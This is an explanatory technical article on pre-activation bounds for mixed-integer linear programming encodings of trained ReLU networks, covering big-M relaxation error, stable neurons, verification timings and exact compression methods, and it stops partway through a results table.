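# Computing and tightening pre-activation bounds for mixed-integer encodings of neural networks

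## What are pre-activation bounds, and why does an integer program need them?

Pre-activation bounds are a lower and an upper limit on the value entering a neuron of a neural network. Researchers compute them when they rewrite a trained network as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimization problem for which general-purpose solvers can prove their answers correct. They can then use a solver to prove that no small change to an image alters the label the network gives it, or to find the best operating point of a chemical process that the network imitates. The program needs bounds for every neuron, and their quality strongly affects how long the solver runs.

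### The network

A feed-forward network sends numbers through a sequence of layers, without loops. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation, written a. The neuron then applies an activation function, which in a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is h = max(0, a). If a is positive, it passes through unchanged and the neuron is called active; if a is negative, it becomes zero and the neuron is called inactive. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

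The weights and biases are constants here because the network is already trained. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, point out that the same rewriting does not suit training, where the weights are also unknown and multiplying them by the unknown neuron outputs would make the model nonlinear.

A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1]. Its first layer has two neurons and its second has four, named A, B, C and D. The last two columns of the table show the values in the network for one input, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = −0.2.

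| Neuron | Pre-activation | Value of a | Value of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 = x1 + x2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | a2 = x1 − x2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A | h1 + h2 − 5 | −3.8 | 0 |
| B | h1 + h2 − 3.5 | −2.3 | 0 |
| C | h1 + h2 − 2.5 | −1.3 | 0 |
| D | h1 + h2 − 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The four neurons of the second layer share one weighted sum and differ only in their bias, so any difference in how a bounding method treats them comes from the bias.

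A bound is a stronger claim than anything in the last two columns because it has to hold for every point of the input square, and running the network on any number of sample points cannot establish that. The bounds are easy to find for the first layer, where a1 ranges from −2 at (−1, −1) to 2 at (1, 1) and a2 has the same range. For the second layer, the bounds depend on how h1 and h2 vary together, and the methods for computing them differ mainly in how much of that dependence they capture.

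### The question and the integer program

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, define verification as deciding whether a property of the network's output holds for all inputs in a bounded set, the input domain. In their main case, an image classifier, the domain contains every valid image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from those of a given image, and the property is that the correct label keeps the highest score. Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities and has no linear encoding. Because softmax preserves the order of the scores, the verifier can drop that layer and compare the scores directly.

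Other questions have the same form. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest interval, up to a tolerance, that contains every output the network can produce on the domain. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, studied a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. In one query, they took a small box of states in which the pole leans to one side, and used a solver to search for a state where the controller rates the corrective push less than 100 units above the opposite push. The solver found none, so the controller rates the corrective push at least 100 units higher throughout the box.

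To answer such a question with a solver, we write it as an optimization problem. A linear program (LP) maximizes or minimizes a linear function of real-valued variables under linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be integers, which in the programs considered here are binary (0 or 1). Dutta and colleagues note that solvers handle LPs efficiently, while MILPs are NP-hard and the best known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

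For verification, the variables are the network's inputs and the values inside it. The constraints describe the input domain, the computation of each neuron, and the negation of the property being verified, for instance that some wrong label scores higher than the correct one. If no assignment satisfies all the constraints, the property holds on the entire domain. If the solver finds an assignment that does, its input values are a counterexample.

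Solvers usually search by branch and bound. They start from the LP relaxation, the linear program left when each binary variable may take any value from 0 to 1. Relaxing can only add solutions, so the relaxed optimum limits how good the true optimum can be. If the relaxed solution sets a binary variable to a fraction such as 0.4, the solver splits the problem in two, fixing that variable at 0 in one part and at 1 in the other, and relaxes each part again. It discards a part when the relaxation has no solution, or when its limit is no better than a solution already found. According to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026), the search stops once the gap between the best solution found and the best remaining limit falls below a tolerance.

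### Encoding one neuron

All of the network except the ReLU is linear already. The rule h = max(0, a) is not, and this is where the bounds come in. Let l and u be numbers with l ≤ a ≤ u for every input in the domain, and let z be a binary variable. The encoding is:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ uz
- h ≤ a − l(1 − z)
- z is 0 or 1

The inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a force h to be at least max(0, a) but allow it to be larger. The other two inequalities give upper bounds on h, and z determines which bound applies.

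When z = 1, the term with l vanishes and leaves h ≤ a, which together with h ≥ a gives h = a. Since h ≥ 0, this case is possible only when a is not negative. The remaining inequality, h ≤ u, already holds because a never exceeds u.

When z = 0, the constraints h ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0 give h = 0, so h ≥ a can hold only if a ≤ 0. The remaining constraint becomes 0 ≤ a − l, which again always holds because a is never below l.

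So z = 1 means the neuron is active, and z = 0 means it is inactive. (Lomuscio and Maganti, and Dutta and colleagues, use the opposite convention.) When a is exactly 0, z can take either value and the output is still 0. Optimization researchers call this a big-M encoding, where M is the traditional letter for a constant big enough that an inequality has no effect when it should not apply. Here u and −l are those constants. The program needs them because z could not switch a linear inequality off without a finite number in those places.

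Fischetti and Jo write the same model with an extra variable s for the negative part, so that a = h − s, h ≤ uz and s ≤ −l(1 − z). A switch such as z is necessary because, without one, a solver could add the same amount to h and s and still satisfy a = h − s, so h would have no definite value. They note that minimizing h + s would not fix this, because the objective would then favor small pre-activations and misrepresent the network.

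Modern solvers also accept the switch as a logical rule without explicit constants, such as "if z = 0, then h ≤ 0", but bounds are still needed. Fischetti and Jo entered their model using rules of this kind. The solver either converts the rule into inequalities, with constants it derives from the limits on the inputs, or handles the rule inside its search. Fischetti and Jo found that these automatic constants can be rather inaccurate. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, kept explicit bounds because formulations without them tend to produce very hard instances.

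When the encoding is applied to every neuron, it reproduces the network. Once the inputs are fixed, every pre-activation and output in the program can only take the value the network would compute, so any input in the domain extends to a full solution. However, some combinations of binary values do not extend to a solution. In the example network, setting z to 0 for neurons 1 and 2 makes h1 and h2 zero. Neuron D then has a pre-activation of −1, so its z cannot be 1. With six neurons there are 64 combinations of binary values, and the solver has to determine which of them some input can produce.

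### Loose bounds and wrong bounds

The check of the two cases required l and u to be valid, but not close to the true range. At the input (0.6, −0.2), neuron 1 of the example has a1 = 0.4. With the exact bounds −2 and 2, choosing z = 1 gives h1 = 0.4, while z = 0 would require h1 to be at most 0 and at least 0.4, which is impossible. The outcome is the same with bounds of −100 and 100. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) notes that tightness does not affect the correctness of the formulation, but that very large bounds may slow the solver down. They do so by weakening the LP relaxation.

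A bound that is too tight excludes valid inputs from the program. Suppose we set u = 1 for neuron 1, whose pre-activation can reach 2. At the input (0.8, 0.6), the pre-activation is 1.4. The constraints then require h1 to be at least 1.4, but also at most 1 if z = 1 or at most 0 if z = 0, so the program has no solution for this input. The same happens wherever x1 + x2 exceeds 1, which is one eighth of the input square.

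A wrong lower bound is just as harmful, though this is less obvious because an inactive neuron outputs 0 however negative its pre-activation is. If the same neuron is given l = −1, an input with a1 = −1.5 becomes infeasible, because z = 0 requires h1 ≤ −0.5 and z = 1 requires h1 ≤ −1.5, and both contradict h1 ≥ 0.

An invalid bound can remove some of the network's behavior from the program, but it cannot add behavior that the network lacks. Whatever the values of l and u, z = 1 still forces h = a ≥ 0 and z = 0 still forces h = 0 ≥ a. A counterexample found with an invalid bound is therefore real. But if every counterexample lies in the part of the domain that the bound removed, the solver finds none and the user wrongly concludes that the property holds. For a verifier, such a false proof is the worse mistake, which is why methods for computing bounds allow loose bounds but not invalid ones.

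Valid bounds always exist when the input domain is bounded, since each pre-activation is then a finite sum of bounded terms. Bounds computed for one domain remain valid on any part of it, though they are usually looser than necessary there. They may fail on a larger domain.

### Stable and unstable neurons

If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active on the whole input domain, so h = a. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive on the whole domain, so h = 0. Tjeng and colleagues call these neurons stably active and stably inactive, and neither kind needs a binary variable. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable and keeps its binary variable. In Tsay's formulation, the number of free binary variables equals the number of unstable neurons.

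Both first-layer neurons of the example are unstable, since their bounds are −2 and 2. If the domain is restricted so that x1 and x2 lie in [0, 1], a1 ranges from 0 to 2 and neuron 1 becomes stable. Neuron 2 then has bounds −1 and 1 and remains unstable. Stability in this sense also depends on the computed bounds, so a neuron that never changes state on the domain still counts as unstable if its bounds are too loose to prove it.

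### Where the practice came from

In 2017, several groups applied binary variables, already a textbook device for piecewise-linear functions, to trained ReLU networks. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used interval arithmetic to compute a separate constant M for each neuron, and dropped the binary variable where the sign of the pre-activation was certain. Lomuscio and Maganti asked only for a "sufficiently large" M. Dutta and colleagues used either a very large constant in place of infinity or a quick estimate from the weights and a box around the inputs. All three used the same M on both sides of zero, so a neuron ranging from −1 to 50 would get −50 as its lower bound. Fischetti and Jo used separate constants for the two sides and tightened them neuron by neuron. They did not claim the model as new because another group had independently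 proposed a similar one for counting the linear pieces of a network. Tjeng and colleagues also kept the lower and upper bounds, l and u, separate, and computed them over the small domain around each image instead of over all valid images.

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoding as still the most popular approach for ReLU networks, and adds that even leading solvers cope only with relatively small networks of a few hidden layers. Tjeng and colleagues, by contrast, verified a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Much of the difference probably comes from the input domain. Around a single image, a large share of the neurons can be proved stable, while a network that imitates a chemical process has to be searched over its whole operating range.

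## Why do loose bounds make the integer program harder to solve?

Loose but valid bounds keep the integer program exact, but they weaken its LP relaxation, which the solver uses at every step of branch and bound. When the relaxation allows z to be a fraction, l and u determine how far a neuron's output h can be from the true value max(0, a). This is why Plate and colleagues write that the difficulty of these problems depends on the size of the big-M constants.

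### The relaxed neuron

Take an unstable neuron, so that l < 0 < u, and let z be any number from 0 to 1. Two inequalities limit h from above:

- h ≤ uz
- h ≤ a − l(1 − z)

Raising z loosens the first and tightens the second. To eliminate z, multiply the first inequality by −l and the second by u. Both factors are positive, so the inequalities keep their direction. When we add the results, the terms containing z cancel and leave (u − l)h ≤ ua − lu, or

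h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The relaxation allows every h up to this line, because setting z = (a − l)/(u − l), which always lies between 0 and 1, makes both original limits equal to the new one.

With a on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical axis, the line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, it encloses a triangle whose third corner is the origin. The true ReLU follows the two lower sides. Grimstad and Andersson conclude from the formula that a relaxed neuron can have a positive output even when its pre-activation is negative, and that the upper limit depends on both l and u, so tightening either one lowers it.

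The relaxation error is the vertical distance between the upper line and the true ReLU. It is zero at a = l and a = u and largest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 and the relaxation allows

−lu/(u − l).

The triangle's area is −lu/2, which is half its width, u − l, times the error at zero.

Neuron D of the example network has the pre-activation h1 + h2 − 1, whose true range is −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as independent. Each can reach 2, so it gives an upper bound of 3, even though they never both reach 2 at the same input. A linear program that captures part of the dependence gives an upper bound of 2. All three pairs of bounds in the table are valid.

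| Bounds on D | Error at a = 0 | Area of the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 3] | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| [−1, 2] | 0.67 | 1 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Halving the width of the interval, from 4 to 2, cuts the error by only a third because the lower bound stays at −1. The error at zero is always smaller than both −l and u, so D's error would stay below 1 however large u became. Tightening the bound nearer to zero therefore reduces the error more. Starting from [−1, 3], a small increase in l would reduce the error nine times as much as an equal decrease in u, if both changes were valid.

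Even the exact bounds leave an error of 0.5, which the solver can remove only by fixing z. Some encodings have a tighter relaxation. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) splits each neuron's weighted sum into groups and gives each group its own auxiliary variable. Using more groups makes the relaxation tighter but the program larger. This encoding also needs bounds, both for each group and for the whole sum.

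### One constant for both sides

Several early encodings used a single constant, M = max(−l, u), in place of both u and −l. The upper line then becomes h ≤ (a + M)/2, with an error of M/2 at a = 0. For neuron D, with bounds [−1, 3], M is 3 and the error is 1.5, twice the error with separate bounds. The single constant also allows h = 1 at the lower end of the range, a = −1, where the separate bounds force h to be 0.

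Replacing separate lower and upper bounds with one symmetric constant M changes nothing if the interval is already symmetric, such as [−1, 1]. The loss grows as the interval becomes more lopsided, because the error with M depends on the larger bound in absolute value, while the smaller one limits the error when the bounds are separate. For a neuron ranging from −1 to 50, the error is 0.98 with separate bounds and 25 with the symmetric constant. Keeping the bounds separate takes no extra computation when the user has already computed both to find M.

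### How the error slows the search

The example network is small enough to follow the search by hand. Suppose we want to verify that the output of neuron D never exceeds 1.4 on the input square. This holds, since the true maximum is 1. To prove it, the solver maximizes D's output in the relaxation and can discard any part of the search where the result is at most 1.4. Each part of the search is called a node (of the search tree, not of the network), and the root node is the original problem.

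At the root, no neuron's z is fixed. Neurons 1 and 2 each have bounds −2 and 2, so their upper lines are h1 ≤ (a1 + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (a2 + 2)/2. Since a1 + a2 = 2x1, h1 + h2 can be as large as x1 + 2, which is 3 when x1 = 1. D's pre-activation can then reach 2 in the relaxation, although it never exceeds 1 in the network.

With bounds [−1, 3] on D, its upper line at a = 2 gives an output of 2.25. This is above 1.4, so the solver has to branch. The shortest proof starts by splitting on D:

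1. If D is inactive, its output is 0 and the solver discards the node. If D is active, its output equals its pre-activation, which can still reach 2.
2. The solver splits the active case on neuron 1. With neuron 1 inactive, the limit falls to 1. With neuron 1 active, it remains 2.
3. Splitting that last case on neuron 2 brings both halves down to 1, and the proof is complete.

This takes seven nodes. With bounds [−1, 2], the solver needs only five, because it never has to split on D. It splits on neuron 1, and then on neuron 2 in the half where neuron 1 is active. In all the remaining parts, D's pre-activation is at most 1, where the new upper line allows an output of 1.33. The looser line would have allowed 1.5 there, which is just too high for the solver to discard the node.

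With the exact bounds [−1, 1], branch and bound needs only the root node. This is only because the query asks about the same neuron that the bounds describe, so computing the bounds already did the work of answering it. If D were a hidden neuron in a larger network, the better bounds would instead tighten the relaxation of everything that depends on D. A real solver would also add its own constraints and tighten bounds further, so its node counts would differ from these.

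In a larger network, this effect multiplies because each search node that the solver cannot discard produces two more. If the limits remain too weak for several levels, the number of nodes doubles at each level. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, describe how narrower intervals typically give a stronger relaxation, which gives better limits and leaves fewer nodes to explore.

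The errors also build up from layer to layer. At the input (0, 0), the network computes h1 = h2 = 0, so D's pre-activation is −1 and its output is 0. The relaxation allows h1 and h2 to each be 1 at the same input. This raises D's pre-activation to 1, and with bounds [−1, 3] the upper line then allows an output of 1.5 instead of 0.

This calculation uses exact bounds on neurons 1 and 2. If the bounds were −4 and 4, h1 and h2 could each be 2 at the same input, and D's output could reach 3. Loose bounds also cause problems before the main solve begins, because interval arithmetic computes each layer's bounds from the previous layer's, so the looseness grows with depth.

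### Larger constants and extra binary variables

Loose bounds increase the relaxation error of neurons that are unstable regardless of the bounds, such as D. They also add a binary variable for every stable neuron that they fail to prove stable.

Neuron C, with the pre-activation h1 + h2 − 2.5, shows both effects. Interval arithmetic gives it the bounds [−2.5, 1.5] and an error of 0.94 at a pre-activation of zero. The linear program lowers the upper bound to 0.5 and the error to 0.42, but C still needs a binary variable. With the exact upper bound of −0.5, C is stably inactive, so both the error and the variable disappear.

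A network can have one problem without the other. Tsay points out that its bounds can be narrow but still lie on both sides of zero, or wide but entirely on one side. In one experiment, he changed the training objective to penalize the gap between the network's output and its LP relaxation at the training points. The gap nearly vanished, often falling below 0.01, but the number of unstable neurons did not fall, and the commercial solver Gurobi still had to branch. The experiment separates the two problems by training different networks, not by computing better bounds for the same one.

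Tighter bounds on a fixed network usually both shrink the constants in the encoding and eliminate binary variables, so a shorter run time does not show how much of the speedup came from each.

### Measurements on fixed networks

In 2017, Fischetti and Jo ran an early test of the effect of bounds alone. They trained five small networks, with 24 to 70 hidden neurons, to recognize handwritten digits. For a correctly classified image, the integer program minimized the total pixel change needed to make the network score a particular wrong digit at least 20% above all others. They solved each program in two versions. In the basic version, the commercial solver CPLEX 12.7 derived bounds itself. In the other, it received tightened bounds that they had computed beforehand by solving small integer programs for each neuron.

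The table shows results for 100 runs per network and version, each limited to 300 seconds on a four-core notebook. Node counts and times are averages, and the basic version comes first in each cell.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Solved (%) | Nodes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 100 → 100 | 1,903 → 552 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 97 → 100 | 77,878 → 11,851 | 48.2 → 7.5 |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 64 → 100 | 228,632 → 20,309 | 158.5 → 12.1 |
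| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 24 → 98 | 282,694 → 68,563 | 263.0 → 43.9 |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 7 → 67 | 193,725 → 76,714 | 290.9 → 171.1 |

The tightened bounds reduced the average number of search nodes by a factor of 2.5 to 11. For the larger networks, the averages probably understate the benefit, because unfinished runs count as 300 seconds and their search trees stop growing then. On the largest network, the average gap between the best solution found and the solver's best bound on the optimal value fell from 71.8% to 11.4%.

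The times exclude computing the bounds, for which Fischetti and Jo allowed up to five minutes per bound, although few needed that long. They did not restrict how far a pixel could move, so one set of bounds was valid for all 100 runs. Someone solving a single instance would have to count that time too. Large networks remained hard to solve even with tightened bounds, and Fischetti and Jo reported computing times of an hour or more for networks with 104 or 186 hidden neurons.

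A larger and more recent comparison found a smaller gain. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) trained 1,080 networks to approximate three mathematical functions of two variables, then minimized each network's output with Gurobi 11.0.1. The networks had one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, and two thirds of the networks used a ReLU variant with a capped output. The team solved every problem once with bounds from interval arithmetic and once with bounds from linear programs.

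The linear programs cut the average distance between l and u to 0.54 of its former size, and the share of stable neurons rose by 5.5 percentage points. Solve time fell to 0.57 of its former value (both ratios are geometric means). The number of problems solved within the 300-second limit hardly changed.

Several differences could explain why the effect is weaker than in 2017. Fischetti and Jo tightened their bounds with integer programs, which can give closer bounds than linear programs. Gurobi 11 is also a much newer solver than CPLEX 12.7 and may have handled the loose bounds better. The ratio of 0.57 covers only problems that Gurobi solved with both sets of bounds, so it excludes any that Gurobi solved within the time limit only with the tightened bounds.

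Run time is also an indirect measure, because it combines the number of nodes with the time spent on each. Tsay and colleagues examined the relaxation directly by plotting the lowest and highest outputs it allowed for a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, first with interval bounds and then with bounds from linear programs. The linear-programming bounds brought the relaxation much closer to the true output, but this was a visual comparison on one network.

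In a larger and more recent study of more than 1,000 models, Lastruccio and colleagues removed weights or whole neurons from trained networks. As they removed more, the average distance between l and u fell steadily and the root relaxation gap narrowed. The narrower gap cannot be attributed to tighter bounds alone, because the smaller networks also had fewer binary variables and smaller linear programs, and they no longer computed exactly the same function. Fischetti and Jo's node counts are older and come from very small networks, but they are more direct evidence of the effect of bounds.

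### Indicator constraints

Indicator constraints are logical rules that modern solvers accept in place of explicit big-M constants. For one neuron, the rules are "if z = 0, then h ≤ 0" and "if z = 1, then h ≤ a".

The solver still needs bounds because these rules apply only when z is exactly 0 or 1. At z = 0.5 neither applies, and the remaining inequalities, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, put no upper limit on h. The relaxation is then the same as it would be with infinitely large constants. In the search for the largest output of neuron D, the root would give no finite limit. Splitting on D alone would not be enough, because with D active its output is h1 + h2 − 1, and h1 and h2 have no upper limit until the solver also splits on neurons 1 and 2.

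The solver needs numerical bounds on the variables to obtain a useful limit earlier. It can convert the rules into inequalities, which gives the same triangle as before, or leave them out of the relaxation and use only the plain limits on each variable. Fischetti and Jo's model, which writes a as h − s, includes the limits h ≤ u and s ≤ −l. Because h = a + s, the second limit implies h ≤ a − l.

These two limits, together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, enclose a parallelogram with area −lu, twice that of the triangle. For D with bounds [−1, 3], the error at a = 0 is 1, compared with 0.75 for the triangle. Tighter bounds shrink the parallelogram too.

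Fischetti and Jo's experiment supports this directly, because both versions of their program used indicator constraints and differed only in the bounds. Indicator constraints spare the user from entering a very large constant, which can cause numerical errors, but the quality of the relaxation then depends on the bounds the solver finds. A user who already has good bounds can write the inequalities explicitly, so that the relaxation includes the full triangle from the root onward.

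## What happens to the program when a neuron is proved stable?

A stable neuron needs no binary variable, so the solver never branches on it, and its encoding has no relaxation error. In the example network, the exact bounds prove neurons A, B and C inactive, so the program needs three binary variables instead of six.

### Removing one neuron

For an inactive neuron, the modeler replaces h with the constant 0 and deletes z and the four inequalities. The neuron's outgoing weights then multiply 0, so they drop out of the next layer. Nothing else in the program uses the neuron's pre-activation, so the modeler can also delete the incoming weights.

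For an active neuron, the modeler also removes the binary variable and the inequalities, but later layers still depend on the neuron's output h, so the modeler replaces h with the weighted sum a. For example, when x1 and x2 are restricted to [0, 1], neuron 1 is active, and D's pre-activation changes from h1 + h2 − 1 to x1 + x2 + h2 − 1. The modeler can instead keep h as a continuous variable and add the equation h = a.

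Once an inactive neuron's upper bound is at or below zero, tightening it further does not change the integer program. For neuron B, a linear program gives an upper bound of −0.5 and the exact bound is −1.5, but both lead to the same integer program. An active neuron's encoding doesn't use its bounds either, although interval arithmetic still uses them to bound the next layer.

### Merging a layer into the next

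If every neuron in a layer is stable, the whole layer is a linear function and the modeler can remove it. Suppose first that all its neurons are active. Write W₁ and b₁ for the layer's weights and biases, and W₂ and b₂ for those of the next layer. The layer's outputs are h = W₁x + b₁, where x is the layer's input, so the next layer's pre-activations are

W₂h + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

One matrix multiplication therefore gives new weights and biases that connect the next layer directly to x. If some of the neurons are inactive, the same formula works once their rows of W₁ and entries of b₁ are set to zero.

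In the example network, both first-layer neurons are active when x1 lies in [0.4, 1] and x2 in [−0.4, 0.4], because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from 0 to 1.4. The neurons' outputs sum to 2x1, so the pre-activations of C and D become 2x1 − 2.5 and 2x1 − 1.

Merging can also improve the bounds. Interval arithmetic on the original layers gives h1 + h2 an upper bound of 2.8, which gives C an upper bound of 0.3 and D the bounds [−1, 1.8]. On the merged layer, it gives C an upper bound of −0.5 and D the bounds [−0.2, 1], all exact. This proves that C is inactive and leaves D with the only binary variable. The bounds improve because x2 cancels in the merged formula, whereas interval arithmetic counted it twice in the original one.

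Merging does not always make the program smaller. If a layer of 10 neurons sits between two layers of 100, merging it replaces 2,000 weights with 10,000. In that case the modeler may prefer to keep the small layer as continuous variables, which still removes its binary variables.

If a layer's neurons are all inactive, the next layer receives only zeros, so the network's output is constant on the domain. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) did not expect to merge or collapse whole layers in practice except on very small domains.

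### Activation patterns

An activation pattern lists which neurons are active and which are inactive. For each pattern, the network is a linear function, so a linear program can answer the verification question for the inputs that produce it. A stable neuron has only one possible state, so a network with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k patterns. With the exact bounds, the example network has three unstable neurons and at most 8 patterns, down from 64. Seven of the 8 occur on the input square, all except the pattern with neurons 1 and 2 inactive and D active.

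Plate and colleagues (2025) therefore measured complexity by both the share of stable neurons and the number of linear regions. A linear region is a part of the input domain where the network computes a single linear function, and the number of regions corresponds to the number of activation patterns that at least one input produces. The count of unstable neurons gives only an upper limit on this number.

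Solve time depends on more than the number of patterns, because branch and bound discards many of them together. In the earlier search for the largest output of neuron D, the proof took seven nodes, five or one, depending on D's bounds, although the same three neurons were unstable each time. The number of patterns also doesn't reflect how loose each unstable neuron's relaxation is. The relaxation error is at most 0.01 for a neuron with bounds [−0.01, 5], but can reach 2.5 for one with bounds [−5, 5]. Solve time also depends on the property being proved. If the correct label leads by a wide margin, even a loose relaxation may be enough for a proof.

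### Unstable neurons and verification time

Tjeng and colleagues counted the possibly unstable neurons in networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They computed bounds around each test image, first with interval arithmetic and then, where necessary, with linear programs. They classed a neuron as possibly unstable if neither method could determine the sign of its pre-activation.

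The table gives averages per image. Certified training minimizes a proven upper limit on the network's worst-case loss, and adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. The labels column shows how many of the ten labels the bounds ruled out.

| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Labels ruled out | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
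| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with adversarial training had 4.5 times as many possibly unstable neurons and took almost 39 times as long. The additional unstable neurons may not have caused the longer time, because the networks also differed in their training and in how many labels the bounds ruled out.

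A verifier can rule out a label if the upper bound on its score is below the lower bound on another label's score. This also shrinks the program, because the encoding of the highest score uses a binary variable for each remaining label. Tight bounds on the last layer therefore remove binary variables even if the number of unstable ReLUs stays the same.

The average times also combine bound computation with solving, and easy images with hard ones. For the small certified network, computing the bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds, and the solver settled over 95% of the images without branching. For the adversarially trained network, the solver did not branch on at least half of the images, but it explored more than 20,000 nodes on 1% of the images. It also reached the 1,200-second limit on about 3% of the images, which would account for roughly 36 seconds of the 136-second average.

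Across the table, the number of unstable neurons does not predict time well. The one-layer network and the large convolutional network had about 300 each, but their times were 312 and 46 seconds. This may be partly because the bounds ruled out no labels for the one-layer network. The residual network had the most unstable neurons and took 15 seconds. Many of its images may have been easy because it misclassified 73% of the test images, and a misclassified image is a counterexample without any change to its pixels.

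### Compressing a network without changing its output

Stable neurons are also useful outside verification, because removing them gives a smaller network that computes the same function on the domain. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam's compression algorithm, LEO, deletes inactive neurons and merges fully stable layers, as described above. It can also delete an active neuron whose incoming weights are a combination of the weights of other active neurons in its layer.

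Suppose, for example, that a layer has three active neurons with pre-activations x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 3x1 + x2 + 1. The third output is always twice the first plus the second plus 1. LEO can delete the third neuron and adjust the next layer's weights and biases to make up for it. This removes no binary variables, since active neurons have none.

LEO tests whether a neuron is stable by maximizing and minimizing its pre-activation over an integer program for the earlier layers. It needs only the sign of each optimum, so it can stop a maximization as soon as the solver proves a negative upper bound or finds an input that makes the pre-activation positive.

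Serra and colleagues tested LEO on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 neurons each, with 31 networks per setting. The domain was every image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Without regularization, no neurons were stable. They then trained networks with ℓ1 regularization, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. For the widest networks, a small penalty raised accuracy from 98.00% to 98.14% and let LEO remove 15% of the neurons. A penalty five times as large lowered accuracy to 97.14% and raised the share removed to 31%. Average running times ranged from 28 seconds for the narrowest networks to 456 seconds for the widest, on a laptop processor.

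All the neurons that LEO removed were inactive. With the larger penalty, many others in the widest networks were always active, which brought the share of stable neurons to 77.5%. An integer program for such a network would need about 45 binary variables instead of 200, although the compressed network still has about 138 neurons. The share of neurons removed therefore understates how much stability helps the solver.

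### Testing many neurons with one integer program

LEO solves up to two integer programs per neuron. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with one program for the whole network. Its algorithm, ISA (Identifying Stable Activations), relies on stability being much easier to disprove than to prove. Two inputs are enough to disprove it, one that makes the neuron active and one that makes it inactive, and a single input can provide this evidence for many neurons at once.

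ISA keeps a list of the neuron states, active or inactive, that it has not yet seen. Its integer program finds an input that produces as many of them as possible. For each neuron i not yet seen active, the program has a variable pᵢ with pᵢ ≤ zᵢ, so pᵢ can be 1 only if the neuron is active. For each neuron not yet seen inactive, it has a variable qᵢ with qᵢ ≤ 1 − zᵢ. It maximizes the sum of these variables. If the maximum is zero, no input produces any state still on the list, so every neuron on the list is stable.

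On the example network, the steps are:

1. At first no state has been seen, so every input scores six, one for each neuron. Suppose the solver returns (0.6, −0.2), where neurons 1, 2 and D are active and A, B and C are inactive. The opposite six states remain on the list.
2. The solver looks for an input that produces as many of those six as it can. At (−1, 0), neurons 1, 2 and D are all inactive, so all three are unstable.
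3. Only "A active", "B active" and "C active" remain. The solver proves that the maximum is zero, so all three neurons are stably inactive.

This takes three solves, whereas testing each neuron separately can take up to 12. For N neurons, ISA needs at most N + 1 solves, because each solve after the first either removes a state from the list or ends the procedure.

The algorithm can also use a single solve with a callback, which is user code that the solver runs whenever it finds a solution. The callback removes the newly seen states from the list and adds constraints that fix their variables pᵢ or qᵢ at zero. The solver then continues the same search and stops when it has proved that the maximum is zero.

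Two additions speed this up. Before the solve, a graphics processor runs the training images through the network and removes every state they produce. During the solve, ISA runs the real network on the input values from each LP relaxation, which always gives a valid solution and often reveals new states.

ISA determines the sign of the pre-activation but not its range, so it can eliminate binary variables, but the neurons that remain unstable still need l and u from another method. ISA also gives less than separate tests on each neuron if it stops early. Completed results from separate tests remain valid, but an ISA proof that, for example, at most three of the remaining states can occur together does not show that any particular neuron is stable.

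Serra and colleagues found ISA faster than LEO's neuron-by-neuron tests, with a median speedup of 83 times on MNIST and 183 times on CIFAR-10. The next table shows how the time grew with depth in their MNIST results for one regularization strength. Each row covers five trained networks, but the averages leave out those that reached the three-hour limit. The accuracy column compares networks trained without and with the penalty.

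| Hidden layers | Accuracy (%) | Neurons removed (%) | Connections removed (%) | Time (s) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 97.92 → 97.91 | 18 | 31 | 3.5 | 0 |
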